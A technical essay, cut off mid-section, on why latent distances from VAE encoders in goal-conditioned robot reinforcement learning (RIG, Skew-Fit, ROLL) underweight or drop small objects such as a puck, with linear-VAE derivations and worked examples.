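# Why goal distances from reconstruction-trained encoders overlook small objects

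## Goal images and learned distances as rewards

In some robot-learning systems, a person supplies a goal image, a photograph of the outcome the robot should bring about. The robot earns more reward the closer its current camera image comes to that photograph. Engineers then do not need to write a new reward for every task or fit sensors to every object, but they do have to decide how to measure closeness. Since 2018, many systems have compared the two images using the output of an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. The encoder is often trained together with a second network, which is trained to rebuild the image from those numbers.

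Suppose a goal image shows a puck on the left of a table and the robot's arm on the right. The robot moves its arm into the pictured pose but never touches the puck. Most of the camera image now matches the goal image, so the reward is high, even though the person who took the picture wanted the puck moved. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) reports this behaviour in simulation with one of the leading methods of the time, but the weakness is older than learned encoders.

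### Learning to reach a picture

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to improve a policy, the rule that picks an action $a$ for each observation $s$. Each action yields a numerical reward $r$, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy for one fixed task, whereas goal-conditioned reinforcement learning also gives the policy a goal $g$ and makes the reward depend on it, so that one policy can serve many tasks.

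Many such methods rely on a function $Q(s,a,g)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ after observing $s$ while the goal is $g$. If $s'$ is the observation that followed the action, training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides of

$$Q(s,a,g) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g).$$

This update doesn't require the robot to have been pursuing $g$ when it made the move, so the program can reuse old experience for new goals if it can work out what the reward would have been.

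In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) used camera images as goals, just as they did for observations. They argued that this was more general than describing the scene by hand, because a hand-made description needs more coordinates when someone adds a second puck, whereas an image has the same number of pixels whatever is on the table. However, an image specifies everything in view. Someone who wants the puck moved also has to photograph the arm in some pose, and the image doesn't show that the pose is incidental. In comments published with the paper by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), a reviewer wrote that goals are usually more abstract than a single image, and that several images can satisfy the same goal.

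### Why raw pixel distance was a poor reward

The simplest measure of closeness compares the two images pixel by pixel. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th pixel of the current image and $x_{g,i}$ for the same pixel of the goal image, the cost is

$$d_{\text{pixel}}(x, x_g) = \sum_i (x_i - x_{g,i})^2.$$

Pixel error is a poor measure of how far the current state is from the goal. For example, once a dark puck on a pale, even table no longer overlaps its target position, the error is the same whether the gap is 5 cm or 20 cm. The pixels differ from the goal image only where the puck is and where it should be, so pushing the puck halfway to the target doesn't increase the reward.

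An object's small size makes the problem worse. Suppose the arm covers 400 pixels and the puck 20, with equal contrast against the table. If neither overlaps its goal position, the arm accounts for 800 mismatched pixels and the puck for 40. Aligning the arm alone removes about 95% of the pixel error.

*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) described this problem in robot manipulation. The system used a video-prediction network trained on images that an unattended robot had collected by interacting with objects. A planner proposed many action sequences, predicted the images each would produce, carried out the first action of the best-scoring sequence, and then planned again. The naive score was the squared pixel error between the predicted image and the goal image. The paper reported that the arm and its shadows dominate this error, and that the planner commonly failed by matching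 the arm's position and disregarding smaller objects. Better prediction would not have helped, because a planner with perfect predictions would still have prioritized matching the arm.

Their own remedy was to have the user specify the goal in more detail. In one version, the user clicks on a pixel of the object and on the place where it should go, and the cost no longer depends on the rest of the image. In the same year, Nair and colleagues kept the goal image alone as the specification but measured distance to it in a learned encoding instead of in pixels.

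### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a latent code $z$, a short list of numbers, each of which is one dimension of the code. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from the code. Because the code is far smaller than the image, the encoder has to compress the image rather than copy its pixels. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) used images of 48 by 48 pixels and, for a task with one puck, a code of four numbers.

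A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the code and puts a price on information. For each image the encoder puts out a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for every dimension $j$ of the code, and the decoder works from a random draw out of that bell curve. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder, $\phi$, and of the decoder, $\psi$, to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\psi;x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\psi(x\,|\,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

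Here $q_\phi(z|x)$ is the encoder's bell curve for the image, $p_\psi(x|z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the image given the code, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension.

The term $\log p_\psi(x|z)$ is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image more accurately, and its negative is the reconstruction loss. Pong and colleagues used a decoder for which this loss is a squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, plus a constant, where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image. Nair and colleagues used a cross-entropy on pixel brightness. Both losses are sums over pixels, like the raw pixel distance.

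The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curve lies from the prior. For these bell curves it comes to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The term is zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1. An encoder that outputs those values for every image gives the decoder no information about the images. The term therefore penalizes the information that the code carries, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A VAE with a weight other than 1 is often called a β-VAE. Nair and colleagues set β to 5 and found that values from about 1 to 10 worked. Pong and colleagues used 20 to 60 in their image-based tasks, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because the two decoders' error terms have different scales.

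Two properties made this model attractive as a source of rewards. The decoder has to work from noisy codes, so nearby codes tend to decode to similar images, and the distance between two codes partly reflects how different their images look. The penalty also pulls the codes towards a known bell curve, so a random code drawn from that curve should represent a plausible scene.

### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

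Nair and colleagues built their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), on both properties. It runs as follows.

1. An exploration policy moves the robot about while the camera stores images. Most of the simulated tasks used 10,000 of them; a task that only involved moving the arm used 100.
2. The program trains a β-VAE on these images. It then fits a bell curve to the codes that come out, since the codes of real images never follow the prior exactly.
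3. At the start of each practice episode, the program draws a goal code $z_g$ from the fitted curve. This is an imagined goal: no camera took the picture, although the decoder can draw it.
4. The policy receives the code of the current image, $z = e(x)$, together with $z_g$, and picks an action. Here $e(x)$ is the encoder's mean, without the noise. The program stores the move.
5. For training, the program pulls stored moves out of memory and gives many of them new goals. In the final version half of the goals are fresh draws from the fitted curve and half are codes of images from later in the same episode. The program computes the reward anew for each goal and updates $Q$ and the policy.
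6. At intervals the program fine-tunes the VAE on a mixture of the original images and those from practice.

The reward in the fifth step is the negative latent distance,

$$r = -\lVert z' - z_g \rVert,$$

where $z'$ is the code of the image after the move. Nair and colleagues chose plain Euclidean distance, which did better in their tests than a distance with weights from the encoder's precision. At test time a user supplies a real goal image, the encoder turns it into $z_g$, and the policy heads for that code. The policy itself never handles a pixel.

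Relabelling, the fifth step, saves robot time. Scoring a stored move against a new goal only requires subtracting one code from another, so one real push can yield training examples for any number of imagined goals. When Nair and colleagues varied the source of the new goals on a simulated pushing task, the even mixture did best by a wide margin, and training without relabelling did much worse.

*Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) objects that an imagined goal, drawn from the VAE's prior, may show a state the robot cannot reach from its current position. A more practical problem is that the VAE can only generate what its training images contain. If the robot rarely bumps into the puck, nearly all the images, and therefore nearly all the goals, show the puck in its starting place. It is unclear how far the original results avoided this problem. The 2018 paper describes training the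 VAE on images from a random policy, but a year later Pong and colleagues, the same six researchers, wrote that the earlier method had pre-trained its VAE on images drawn uniformly from all the states of each environment. Those images would show the puck everywhere on the table, making it much easier for the encoder to learn where the puck can be.

Skew-Fit, the method of that later paper, attacks the shortage directly. It estimates how common each stored image is under the current VAE and resamples the images with weights

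$$w(x) \propto q(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where $q(x)$ is the estimated density. With $\alpha = -1$, an image that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much; with $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. Skew-Fit trains the VAE on the reweighted collection and takes practice goals from it, either out of the collection itself or out of the retrained VAE. Each round should therefore widen the range of scenes that the robot attempts, and Pong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the goals converge to an even spread over all reachable states. It also does away with the pre-training.

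On the simulated pushing task, the reweighting roughly halved the puck's final distance from its goal. On a real door, RIG without the reweighting only began to open the door after five hours of practice, while RIG with the reweighting was close to perfect after five and a half. Pong and colleagues attribute the difference to the goals, because the imagined goals always showed a closed door without the reweighting. Skew-Fit changed which goals the robot practises and which images the encoder trains on, but the reward was still the same latent distance.

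### What RIG's results measured

Nair and colleagues tested RIG on simulated tasks with a seven-jointed Sawyer arm: reaching to a position, pushing one puck, pushing two, opening a door, and picking up a ball. They compared it with several earlier methods, which they had to adapt because none could pursue arbitrary goal images without a hand-made reward. One used the distance between codes in an ordinary autoencoder, without the VAE's noise and information penalty. Another, hindsight experience replay (HER), worked on raw images and took its reward from pixel error. They also compared RIG with an "oracle" that had access to the true positions of everything. RIG beat the adapted methods on every task and came near the oracle. It did better than the oracle with two pucks, which the researchers thought was probably because a reward from true positions can trap a policy in poor solutions.

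The comparison with HER doesn't test the distance alone, since HER also had to learn its policy from pixels instead of codes. Nair and colleagues isolated the reward by keeping all of RIG except the latent distance, which they replaced with pixel error. They computed this error by decoding each imagined goal into an image. RIG learned the pushing task faster with the latent distance. So the code did improve on pixels as a reward. The improvement was smaller than the comparison with HER suggests, but the evidence for it is better.

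They then moved to a physical arm. Reaching took about 10,000 samples, or roughly an hour of robot time, and pushing about 25,000. Over 15 test runs of the pushing task they measured by hand how far the puck ended from its goal:

| Method | Puck's final distance from its goal (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| RIG | 4.5 ± 2.5 cm |
| HER with pixel error | 14.9 ± 5.4 cm |

The 4.5 cm figure is the paper's most informative result for this question because it excludes the arm's position. A policy that always parked the arm and ignored the puck would be unlikely to score 4.5 cm, so some information about the puck must have reached the reward. But the figure is an average over goal images. If the goal image shows the arm right beside the puck, moving the arm to its pose along a path that pushes the puck nearly completes the task. The average doesn't separate these images from ones where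 the arm and puck are apart, as in the opening example.

The simulated scores are less informative about the puck because they measured the distance of the objects to their goals and counted the arm as one of the objects. In the pushing task, the goal was a position for the robot's hand and one for the puck, so a policy that moved the hand to the right place and never touched the puck would have improved its score.

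The researchers defined the goal as the entire image, which includes the arm's pose, so none of this was an oversight on their terms. But it means that RIG's simulated learning curves cannot show how well the latent distance worked for the object itself. Pong and colleagues scored their own version of the task by the puck alone. The NIPS reviewer had also asked for a plot of the learned reward against the oracle's hand-specified one, which would have shown this more directly.

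Later work widely adopted this method. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) used RIG and Skew-Fit as the lower layer of a robot that follows short commands such as "move blue puck North". *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) builds on RIG, and *GoalLadder* (2025) still rewards an agent with the negative Euclidean distance between the codes of the current image and a goal image.

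A second large family of systems also trains by reconstruction but need not use a goal image. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced Dreamer in *Dream to Control* (2019). Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts how the latent code will change under given actions, and then improves its policy on imagined sequences of codes. Its training objective combines the VAE's two terms, image reconstruction and an information penalty with weight β, with a term for predicting the reward that the environment supplies. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), the later DreamerV3 also learns its dynamics by reconstructing images. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes how a related system, DayDreamer, learned online on a real robot.

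### Cure or inheritance

There is good reason to expect a learned distance to correct the pixel distance's bias against small objects. The four-number code that Pong and colleagues used for the pushing task has as many dimensions as the task has moving coordinates: two for the hand and two for the puck. Kanu and colleagues chose six dimensions to match an arm and two pucks. If training assigned one dimension to each coordinate, on similar scales, a misplaced puck would add as much to the distance as a misplaced arm, however few pixels the puck covered. This expectation persists in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), which cites the old observation about arms and pixel distances as the reason world models measure the distance to a goal in a learned space.

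The encoder learns what to keep from a reconstruction loss summed over pixels. Because the arm covers more pixels than a small object, the encoder may still devote more of its code to the arm. Some evidence suggests that learned features alone don't solve this problem. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) compared how strongly image distances penalised a small displacement of the hand and a misplaced object in simulated manipulation tasks. Every distance tested, including one on the features of a modern pretrained network, gave more weight to the hand. Measuring distance between codes instead of pixels may have removed the arm's advantage, or it may have moved that advantage from the reward into the encoder's training, where it is harder to see.

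## What a pixel reconstruction loss keeps, and how it shapes distance

Papers on world models often attribute the neglect of small objects to the small area they cover. *Dreaming* (2020), which trains a world model without a decoder, traces the problem to the reconstruction loss, where a small object's pixel errors are insignificant beside those of everything else in view and so give the encoder only a weak training signal. *TaskSense* (2026) says that preserving the whole scene becomes inefficient when the relevant objects fill little of the image, and *StarWM* (2026) describes capacity wasted on large irrelevant areas. These explanations don't establish that an object's share of the code is proportional to the pixels it covers.

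The simplest kind of VAE has an exact solution. In that solution, an object's size determines whether the latent code includes the object at all. If the object is included, its size also affects how much it adds to the latent distance, but much more weakly.

### The linear case

In a linear VAE, the encoder and decoder each only multiply by a matrix and add a constant. The solution is based on principal component analysis (PCA), which breaks the variation in a set of images into uncorrelated patterns. The first pattern accounts for as much of the pixel variance as any single pattern can, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. One pattern could capture whether the puck is on the left or the right. The variance along a pattern, summed over pixels, is $\lambda$. Probabilistic PCA treats each image as a combination of a few patterns plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$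 on every pixel.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that the best linear VAE with $\beta = 1$ is the solution of probabilistic PCA, with one pattern for each dimension of the code. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved the linear VAE for any $\beta$ and found that $\beta$ and the decoder's noise variance $\sigma^2$ affect the solution only through their product, $s = \beta\sigma^2$.

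For a single pattern the result takes a few lines. Let $a$ be an image's position along the pattern, with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$. The encoder outputs the mean code $va$ and adds noise of variance $\tau$, and the decoder multiplies the noisy code by $w$. The average cost is

$$C = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[(1-wv)^2\lambda + w^2\tau\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\big[v^2\lambda + \tau - 1 - \ln\tau\big].$$

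The first bracket is the squared error. It consists of the part of the pattern that the decoder fails to restore and the code noise that it passes on to the image. The second bracket is the information penalty. Setting the derivatives for $\tau$ and $v$ to zero gives

$$\tau = \frac{s}{w^2+s}, \qquad v = \frac{w}{w^2+s},$$

and the derivative for $w$ then leaves two possibilities: $w = 0$, or $w^2 = \lambda - s$. A square cannot be negative, so the second is available only if $\lambda > s$. In that case

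$$\text{variance of the mean code} = 1 - \frac{s}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{variance of the encoder's noise} = \frac{s}{\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda \le s$, the best choice is $w = v = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. The encoder then outputs the same bell curve for every image, and the decoder ignores it. This is a collapsed dimension, and the phenomenon is known as posterior collapse. It happens because using the dimension would increase the information term of the loss by more than it would reduce the reconstruction term.

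Lucas and colleagues showed that the information penalty, which is usually blamed, isn't solely responsible. The same patterns disappear from probabilistic PCA, which has no such penalty, if $\sigma^2$ is fixed at too high a value. A model that assumes a lot of pixel noise can explain a small variation as noise instead of representing it. Wang and Ziyin point out that some collapse may be desirable, since dropping weak patterns removes real noise from the code. This is a problem for a robot when the model also treats a small puck as noise.

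### An arm and a puck

The example below derives a goal distance from these formulas, which neither paper does. Its numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured or taken from published results.

Suppose an arm covers 400 pixels and a puck 12, and both differ from the table by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each is equally often in one of two places that don't overlap, and the two move independently. When an object of area $A$ and contrast $c$ changes places, $2A$ pixels change by $c$, so the squared pixel distance between the two images is $2Ac^2$. The two positions lie equally far on either side of the average image, which makes the variance a quarter of that:

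$$\lambda = \frac{A c^2}{2}.$$

This comes to 50 for the arm and 1.5 for the puck. An object's two encoded positions are at plus and minus one standard deviation of its code dimension, so the squared distance between them is $4(1 - s/\lambda)$.

| Squared distance between an object's two positions | Arm | Puck | Arm ÷ puck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 200 | 6 | 33 |
| Latent code, $s = 1$ | 3.92 | 1.33 | 2.9 |
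| Latent code, $s = 2$ | 3.84 | 0 | no finite ratio |
| Latent code weighted by encoder precision, $s = 1$ | 196 | 2 | 98 |

At $s = 1$, the code shrinks the arm's advantage over the puck in squared distance from a factor of 33 to about 3. The variances of the mean code and the noise add up to 1 in every dimension, so the mean code's variance in the arm's dimension can't exceed 1, however many pixels the arm covers. RIG's reward uses the unsquared distance, where the arm's advantage is a factor of 5.8 in pixels and 1.7 in the code. If both objects are out of place, moving only the arm to its goal removes 83% of the pixel distance but 50% of the latent distance. Moving only the puck to its goal removes 1.5% of the pixel distance and 14% of the latent distance.

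A learned code can therefore give the objects fairly balanced weight in the distance, but a modest change in one training setting can make the distance ignore the puck. At $s = 2$, the puck's variance of 1.5 lies below the threshold, so its dimension collapses. Moving the puck then no longer changes the code, and a robot that matches the arm's pose receives the full reward wherever the puck is.

### Area is not capacity

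An object's area affects its squared latent distance much more near the threshold than far above it. At $s = 1$, doubling the puck's area would double its squared distance from 1.33 to 2.67, while making the arm ten times larger would raise its squared distance only from 3.92 to 3.99.

The amount of information encoded in a dimension grows with the logarithm of $\lambda/s$. The average penalty on a dimension in use is $\tfrac12\ln(\lambda/s)$, which at $s = 1$ is 1.96 nats for the arm and 0.20 nats for the puck. The arm has 33 times the puck's area but is encoded with only about ten times the information. Making the arm's area ten times larger would add only 1.15 nats.

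Contrast affects $\lambda$ more than area does because $\lambda$ depends on the square of contrast. A puck of the same size with contrast 1 instead of 0.5 has a $\lambda$ of 6, and the code still keeps it at $s = 2$. Weighting errors on the puck's pixels more heavily in the loss would also raise the puck's effective variance. Parts of the image that never change have no variance and take up none of the code, however large they are, because the decoder can store them in its constant. The complaint about large irrelevant areas therefore applies to backgrounds that move or flicker, the case *StarWM* deals with, and not to a bare table.

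Whether the encoder keeps the puck also depends on how often the puck moves. If the puck is in its second place in a fraction $p$ of the images, its variance is $2Ac^2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$ this is 0.54, which is below the threshold at $s = 1$. To reach the threshold, the puck must be in its second place in at least 21% of the images. So if a robot rarely touches the puck, an encoder trained on its images can leave the puck out. Pong and colleagues' reweighting of rare images, which supplies more varied goals, can also help the encoder keep the puck.

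There is still some truth in the argument about weak training signals. By the formula for $C$, using a dimension lowers the loss by

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{s} - 1 - \ln\frac{\lambda}{s}\Big).$$

At $s = 1$ that is $22.5\,\beta$ for the arm and $0.047\,\beta$ for the puck, a ratio of nearly 500. The best possible encoder includes the puck, but including it improves the training objective very little.

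Lowering $s$ would reduce the imbalance between arm and puck, since their squared latent distances both approach 4 as $s$ approaches zero. But the same happens to every other pattern that has its own dimension, including shadows and camera flicker, which would then weigh as much as the puck.

Lucas and colleagues recommend learning $\sigma^2$ along with the model's other parameters. In the linear case, its best value is the average variance of the patterns left out of the code. If the puck were the only thing missing from a one-dimensional code for images of 48 by 48 pixels, that average would be $1.5/2303$, or about 0.00065. The puck's variance would then be far above the threshold, and the code would include the puck as soon as it had a second dimension. Wang and Ziyin doubt that this is a general solution, since they found that some datasets still produce collapse when $\sigma^2$ is learned.

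### Why large parts take up more dimensions

With two positions, each object needs one dimension. Now let an object move among $K$ places that don't overlap, all equally likely. A linear encoder can't put these on one line, because each place involves different pixels. The variation splits into $K-1$ patterns, each with variance

$$\lambda = \frac{A c^2}{K}.$$

An arm with ten places has nine patterns, each with a variance of 10. A puck that still has two places has one pattern, with a variance of 1.5. All ten variances exceed a threshold of $s = 1$, but the puck's is the smallest, so if the code has only four dimensions, all four encode the arm.

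An object can drop out because $\beta$ is large or because the code is short. Wang and Ziyin compare a large $\beta$ to soft thresholding in statistics, which removes the weak patterns and shrinks the rest. A short code is like hard thresholding, which removes the weakest patterns and leaves the others unchanged. Lowering $\beta$ helps when a large $\beta$ is the cause, but not when the code is too short.

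A toy experiment shows how much the length of the code can matter. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, mixed a four-dimensional signal and a four-dimensional distractor into 20 observed numbers, then strengthened the distractor. A VAE with four dimensions soon lost the signal and did worse than random projections of the data. That result alone doesn't show that reconstruction is a bad objective, because ordinary PCA on the same data kept the signal. The signal moved from components 1–4 to components 5–8, where a linear readout could still recover it. At high noise, those four components even beat a model trained without reconstruction, although PCA itself doesn't identify them as the useful ones.

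However, a longer code doesn't restore the balance between the arm and the puck in the latent distance. With all nine of the arm's dimensions in use at $s = 1$, the squared distance between any two of its places is $2K(1 - s/\lambda) = 18$, against 1.33 for the puck. The ratio is back up to 13.5 because the arm occupies nine dimensions, even though each dimension has about the same spread.

Spreading out over more places has the opposite effect on the puck. With three places, its variance per pattern falls to exactly 1, and at $s = 1$ it collapses. In real videos the places overlap, so coarse patterns such as "left half or right half" have more variance than those that fix the exact position. The encoder can keep many of the fine patterns for a large part, but may keep only the coarsest or none for a small object.

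### Nonlinear networks and RIG's loss

The encoders in RIG and its successors are nonlinear, which changes the last result most. A nonlinear network can lay out ten positions along a single dimension, so the arm doesn't need nine dimensions. This makes it conceivable to encode a hand and a puck in four numbers.

The trade between pixels and information remains. Telling the decoder which of $K$ equally likely places an object occupies takes at least $\ln K$ units of information, however clever the encoder. The most it can save in reconstruction, measured in the same units, is

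$$\frac{A c^2}{2s}\Big(1-\frac1K\Big).$$

With ten possible places and $s = 1$, encoding an object's position adds 2.3 to the loss. It lowers the reconstruction term by 45 for the arm but only 1.35 for the puck, so encoding the puck's position still raises the total loss.

Experiments on nonlinear VAEs broadly agree with the linear theory. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 10, 90% of the dimensions collapsed; at 1 it was 27%, at 0.1 it was 3%, and at 0.01 none did. The trend was less regular on CelebA's photographs of faces, where the same values gave 81%, 3%, 33% and 0%. When $\sigma^2$ was learned instead, between 23% and 74% of the MNIST dimensions still collapsed, depending on its starting value. The linear theory doesn't predict that dependence, which suggests that nonlinear training can get stuck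 in a collapsed state that isn't the best one.

Wang and Ziyin also found that their thresholds predicted, at least qualitatively, when a nonlinear VAE lost its dimensions on MNIST. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a criterion that doesn't assume linear networks. With $\beta = 1$, the whole code collapses once $\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest $\lambda$ in the data. This gives a threshold only for the last pattern to be lost, which in a robot scene would be the arm, so it doesn't predict when a puck would be lost.

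The derivation used one noise level for all images, whereas real encoders set a separate level for each. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* that this makes no difference in the linear case. They also found that it matters whether the noise is learned. If the noise is fixed and equal in every dimension, the encoder can spread the surviving patterns over all the dimensions. No dimension is then empty, so counting collapsed dimensions would not reveal that the weak patterns are gone.

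RIG's cross-entropy loss treats each pixel's brightness as the probability of a yes-or-no event. In *The continuous Bernoulli*, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019) criticised this widespread practice because brightness can take any value between 0 and 1, so the loss is not the likelihood of any proper model of the data. They found that correcting the error improved results and made images sharper.

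With cross-entropy, the threshold depends on brightness through $\sigma^2$. For small errors around brightness $x$, cross-entropy behaves like a squared error with $\sigma^2 = x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.09 for a dark one with brightness 0.1. With RIG's $\beta$ of 5, $s$ would be about 1.25 for the grey pixel and 0.45 for the dark one. This estimate is rough because a misplaced puck isn't a small error, but it puts the threshold in the same range as the example's. It also means that the encoder could keep a puck against a dark table but lose the same puck against a grey one.

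### Weighting the distance by precision

Plain Euclidean distance treats a difference of 0.1 the same in every dimension, although the encoder's noise is much larger in some dimensions than in others. It seems natural to correct for this by dividing each squared difference by the noise variance of its dimension, which weights it by the encoder's precision. Nair and colleagues considered this distance because a small value means that the encoder, given the current image, assigns the goal code a high probability.

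In the linear case the weighting undoes the code's main benefit. The noise variance is $s/\lambda$, so the squared distance becomes

$$4\Big(1-\frac{s}{\lambda}\Big)\cdot\frac{\lambda}{s} = \frac{4(\lambda - s)}{s}.$$

At $s = 1$ this is 196 for the arm and 2 for the puck. The ratio is 98, about three times worse than the 33 in raw pixels, because subtracting $s$ removes two thirds of the puck's variance and hardly any of the arm's. For very small $s$, the ratio falls back to 33.

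The same holds for nonlinear VAEs. Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, showed that if each latent dimension of a trained VAE is divided by its noise level, distances in the resulting space match, up to a constant, distances between images under the error measure used to train the decoder. Their result also covers cross-entropy, but it assumes a $\beta$ small enough for the code to capture the data well. The noise level is lower in dimensions to which the image is more sensitive, so dividing by it makes latent distances reflect pixel differences again.

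Nair and colleagues compared latent distance, its precision-weighted version, and pixel error as rewards for RIG. On the simulated pushing task, plain latent distance beat pixel error and did significantly better than the weighted version. The linear model would suggest both results. It also gives the pixel-error reward a ratio of 98, because that reward compared camera images with decoded goals, in which the puck has already faded.

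The researchers instead suspected that very small encoder variances produced drastically large rewards, which made learning harder. The two explanations could both be true, because in the linear model the smallest variances belong to the largest parts of the scene. Scaling down the whole reward would solve the problem if it were only the size of the rewards, but it would not correct an imbalance between arm and puck. The paper lists reward scale among the settings the researchers did not tune, so the test doesn't show which explanation is right. The test's score also counted the arm's position along with the puck's. The result is a good reason to prefer plain distance, but only weak evidence that the pixel bias made the alternative perform worse.

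### Reconstruction in general

Two theoretical papers examine when reconstruction is a sensible way to train an encoder. Both arrive at the same ranking of patterns by variance, though neither deals with robots or goal distances.

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) compared what an encoder needs to reconstruct images with what it needs to classify them. They split small photographs from 200 classes into high-variance and low-variance patterns and trained a classifier on each part. The classifier reached 45% accuracy on the top patterns, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% on the bottom patterns, which held 20%. Autoencoders also learned the top patterns first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. Encoding the puck in the example likewise reduces the reconstruction loss only slightly, so training may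 stop before the encoder learns to include it, even if the best encoder would.

Their formulas assume a linear encoder and decoder. They extend to a powerful nonlinear encoder if the decoder is linear, and otherwise only to the start of training. They also identify conditions under which the conflict goes away:

- For images without a background, rebuilding and classifying needed largely the same patterns, even when the code had only a fifth as many dimensions as the image.
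- A sufficiently long code has room for both kinds of pattern. The length required grows with the resolution and with the complexity of the background.
- Hiding patches of the input and training the network to fill them in helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Adding random noise to the pixels provably made no difference in the linear case.

They also trained pairs of autoencoders that reconstructed images equally well, with an extra classification signal for one of each pair. For a given reconstruction error, accuracy on ten classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the code contains the small part of the image that matters.

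The main alternative is joint embedding, which has no decoder. It trains the encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, while keeping the codes of different images apart. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved both methods exactly for linear networks. They assumed that the data consist of a few useful components and some irrelevant ones with Gaussian variation, and that the two kinds don't mix. Under these assumptions, both methods find the useful components only if the alterations resemble the irrelevant variation closely enough, and more data can't compensate if they don't.

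Reconstruction requires less resemblance than joint embedding when the irrelevant variation is weak, and more when it is strong. If there are no other alterations, reconstruction is better when the strongest irrelevant component varies less than the weakest useful one. The useful components then rank first by variance, so a reconstruction loss picks them out without help.

A puck beside an arm is the opposite case. Suppose the puck's variance of 1.5 is useful, the arm's variance of 50 is irrelevant, and the encoder can keep only one dimension. By their formula, a reconstruction-trained encoder would encode the puck only if the training data contained artificial changes to the arm with more than 32 times the variance of its real movements. With joint embedding, any amount of such change would be enough. But someone has to supply alterations that change the arm and leave the puck alone, which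 requires already knowing which of the two is irrelevant. The arm also isn't really noise. A robot needs its hand's position to push anything, so an encoder that discarded the arm would be useless.

Their tests on deep networks gave a similar result. They applied increasingly severe blur, noise or pixelation to photographs and measured how accurately a linear readout classified them. From the mildest to the most severe level, accuracy fell by an average of 25% for a masked autoencoder, which rebuilds hidden patches, and by 10% to 12% for two joint-embedding methods. These corruptions affect the whole image, though, so the tests don't show whether either kind of encoder retains information about a small object.

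### Missing or outweighed

The example contains two different failures that look alike from the outside, since the robot neglects the puck in both.

The code omits the puck when $s = 2$ or when the code is too short to hold it. Two images that differ only in the puck's position then have the same code, so no distance computed from the code can distinguish them. In a system like RIG, the policy also takes the code as input, so neither the policy nor the reward can depend on where the puck is. Fixing this requires changing what the encoder learns or adding a second source of information about the puck.

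At $s = 1$ the puck's position is fully recoverable from the code, but the puck contributes less to the distance than the arm does. Dividing each dimension by the spread of its mean code, rather than by its noise, would fix this without retraining and give the arm and the puck a squared distance of 4 each.

The rebuilt image is a poor guide to whether the code has kept the puck's position. In the linear model, the decoder restores only a fraction $1 - s/\lambda$ of each deviation from the average image. At $s = 1$, it restores 98% for the arm but only a third for the puck. The puck therefore appears as two faint copies, one in the right place with two thirds of its proper contrast and one in the wrong place with one third. At $s = 2$, both copies have half contrast. Someone inspecting these images could report that the object vanished in both cases, although at $s = 1$ the code still distinguishes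 the puck's two positions perfectly. Telling the cases apart requires measuring the code itself, for example with a linear probe for the puck's position.

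## First view: show the encoder only the objects

A reconstruction loss favours whatever varies most in pixels, so supporters of the first view want to remove the irrelevant parts of an image before encoding it. Wang and colleagues, who developed ROLL, argue that goals in manipulation tasks usually concern movable objects, not the arm or the fixed parts of the scene. ROLL therefore computes its reward from an image of only the objects.

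In the linear example, masking out the arm would remove it from the distance and free the dimensions it occupies in a short code. It would not change the threshold for keeping the puck, so a puck with a variance of 1.5 would still collapse at $s = 2$. Masking should therefore help when the arm dominates the distance or takes up dimensions the object needs, but not when the object is too small to be worth encoding at the chosen $\beta$.

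### How ROLL cuts out the arm

ROLL builds on Skew-Fit and finds the objects by elimination:

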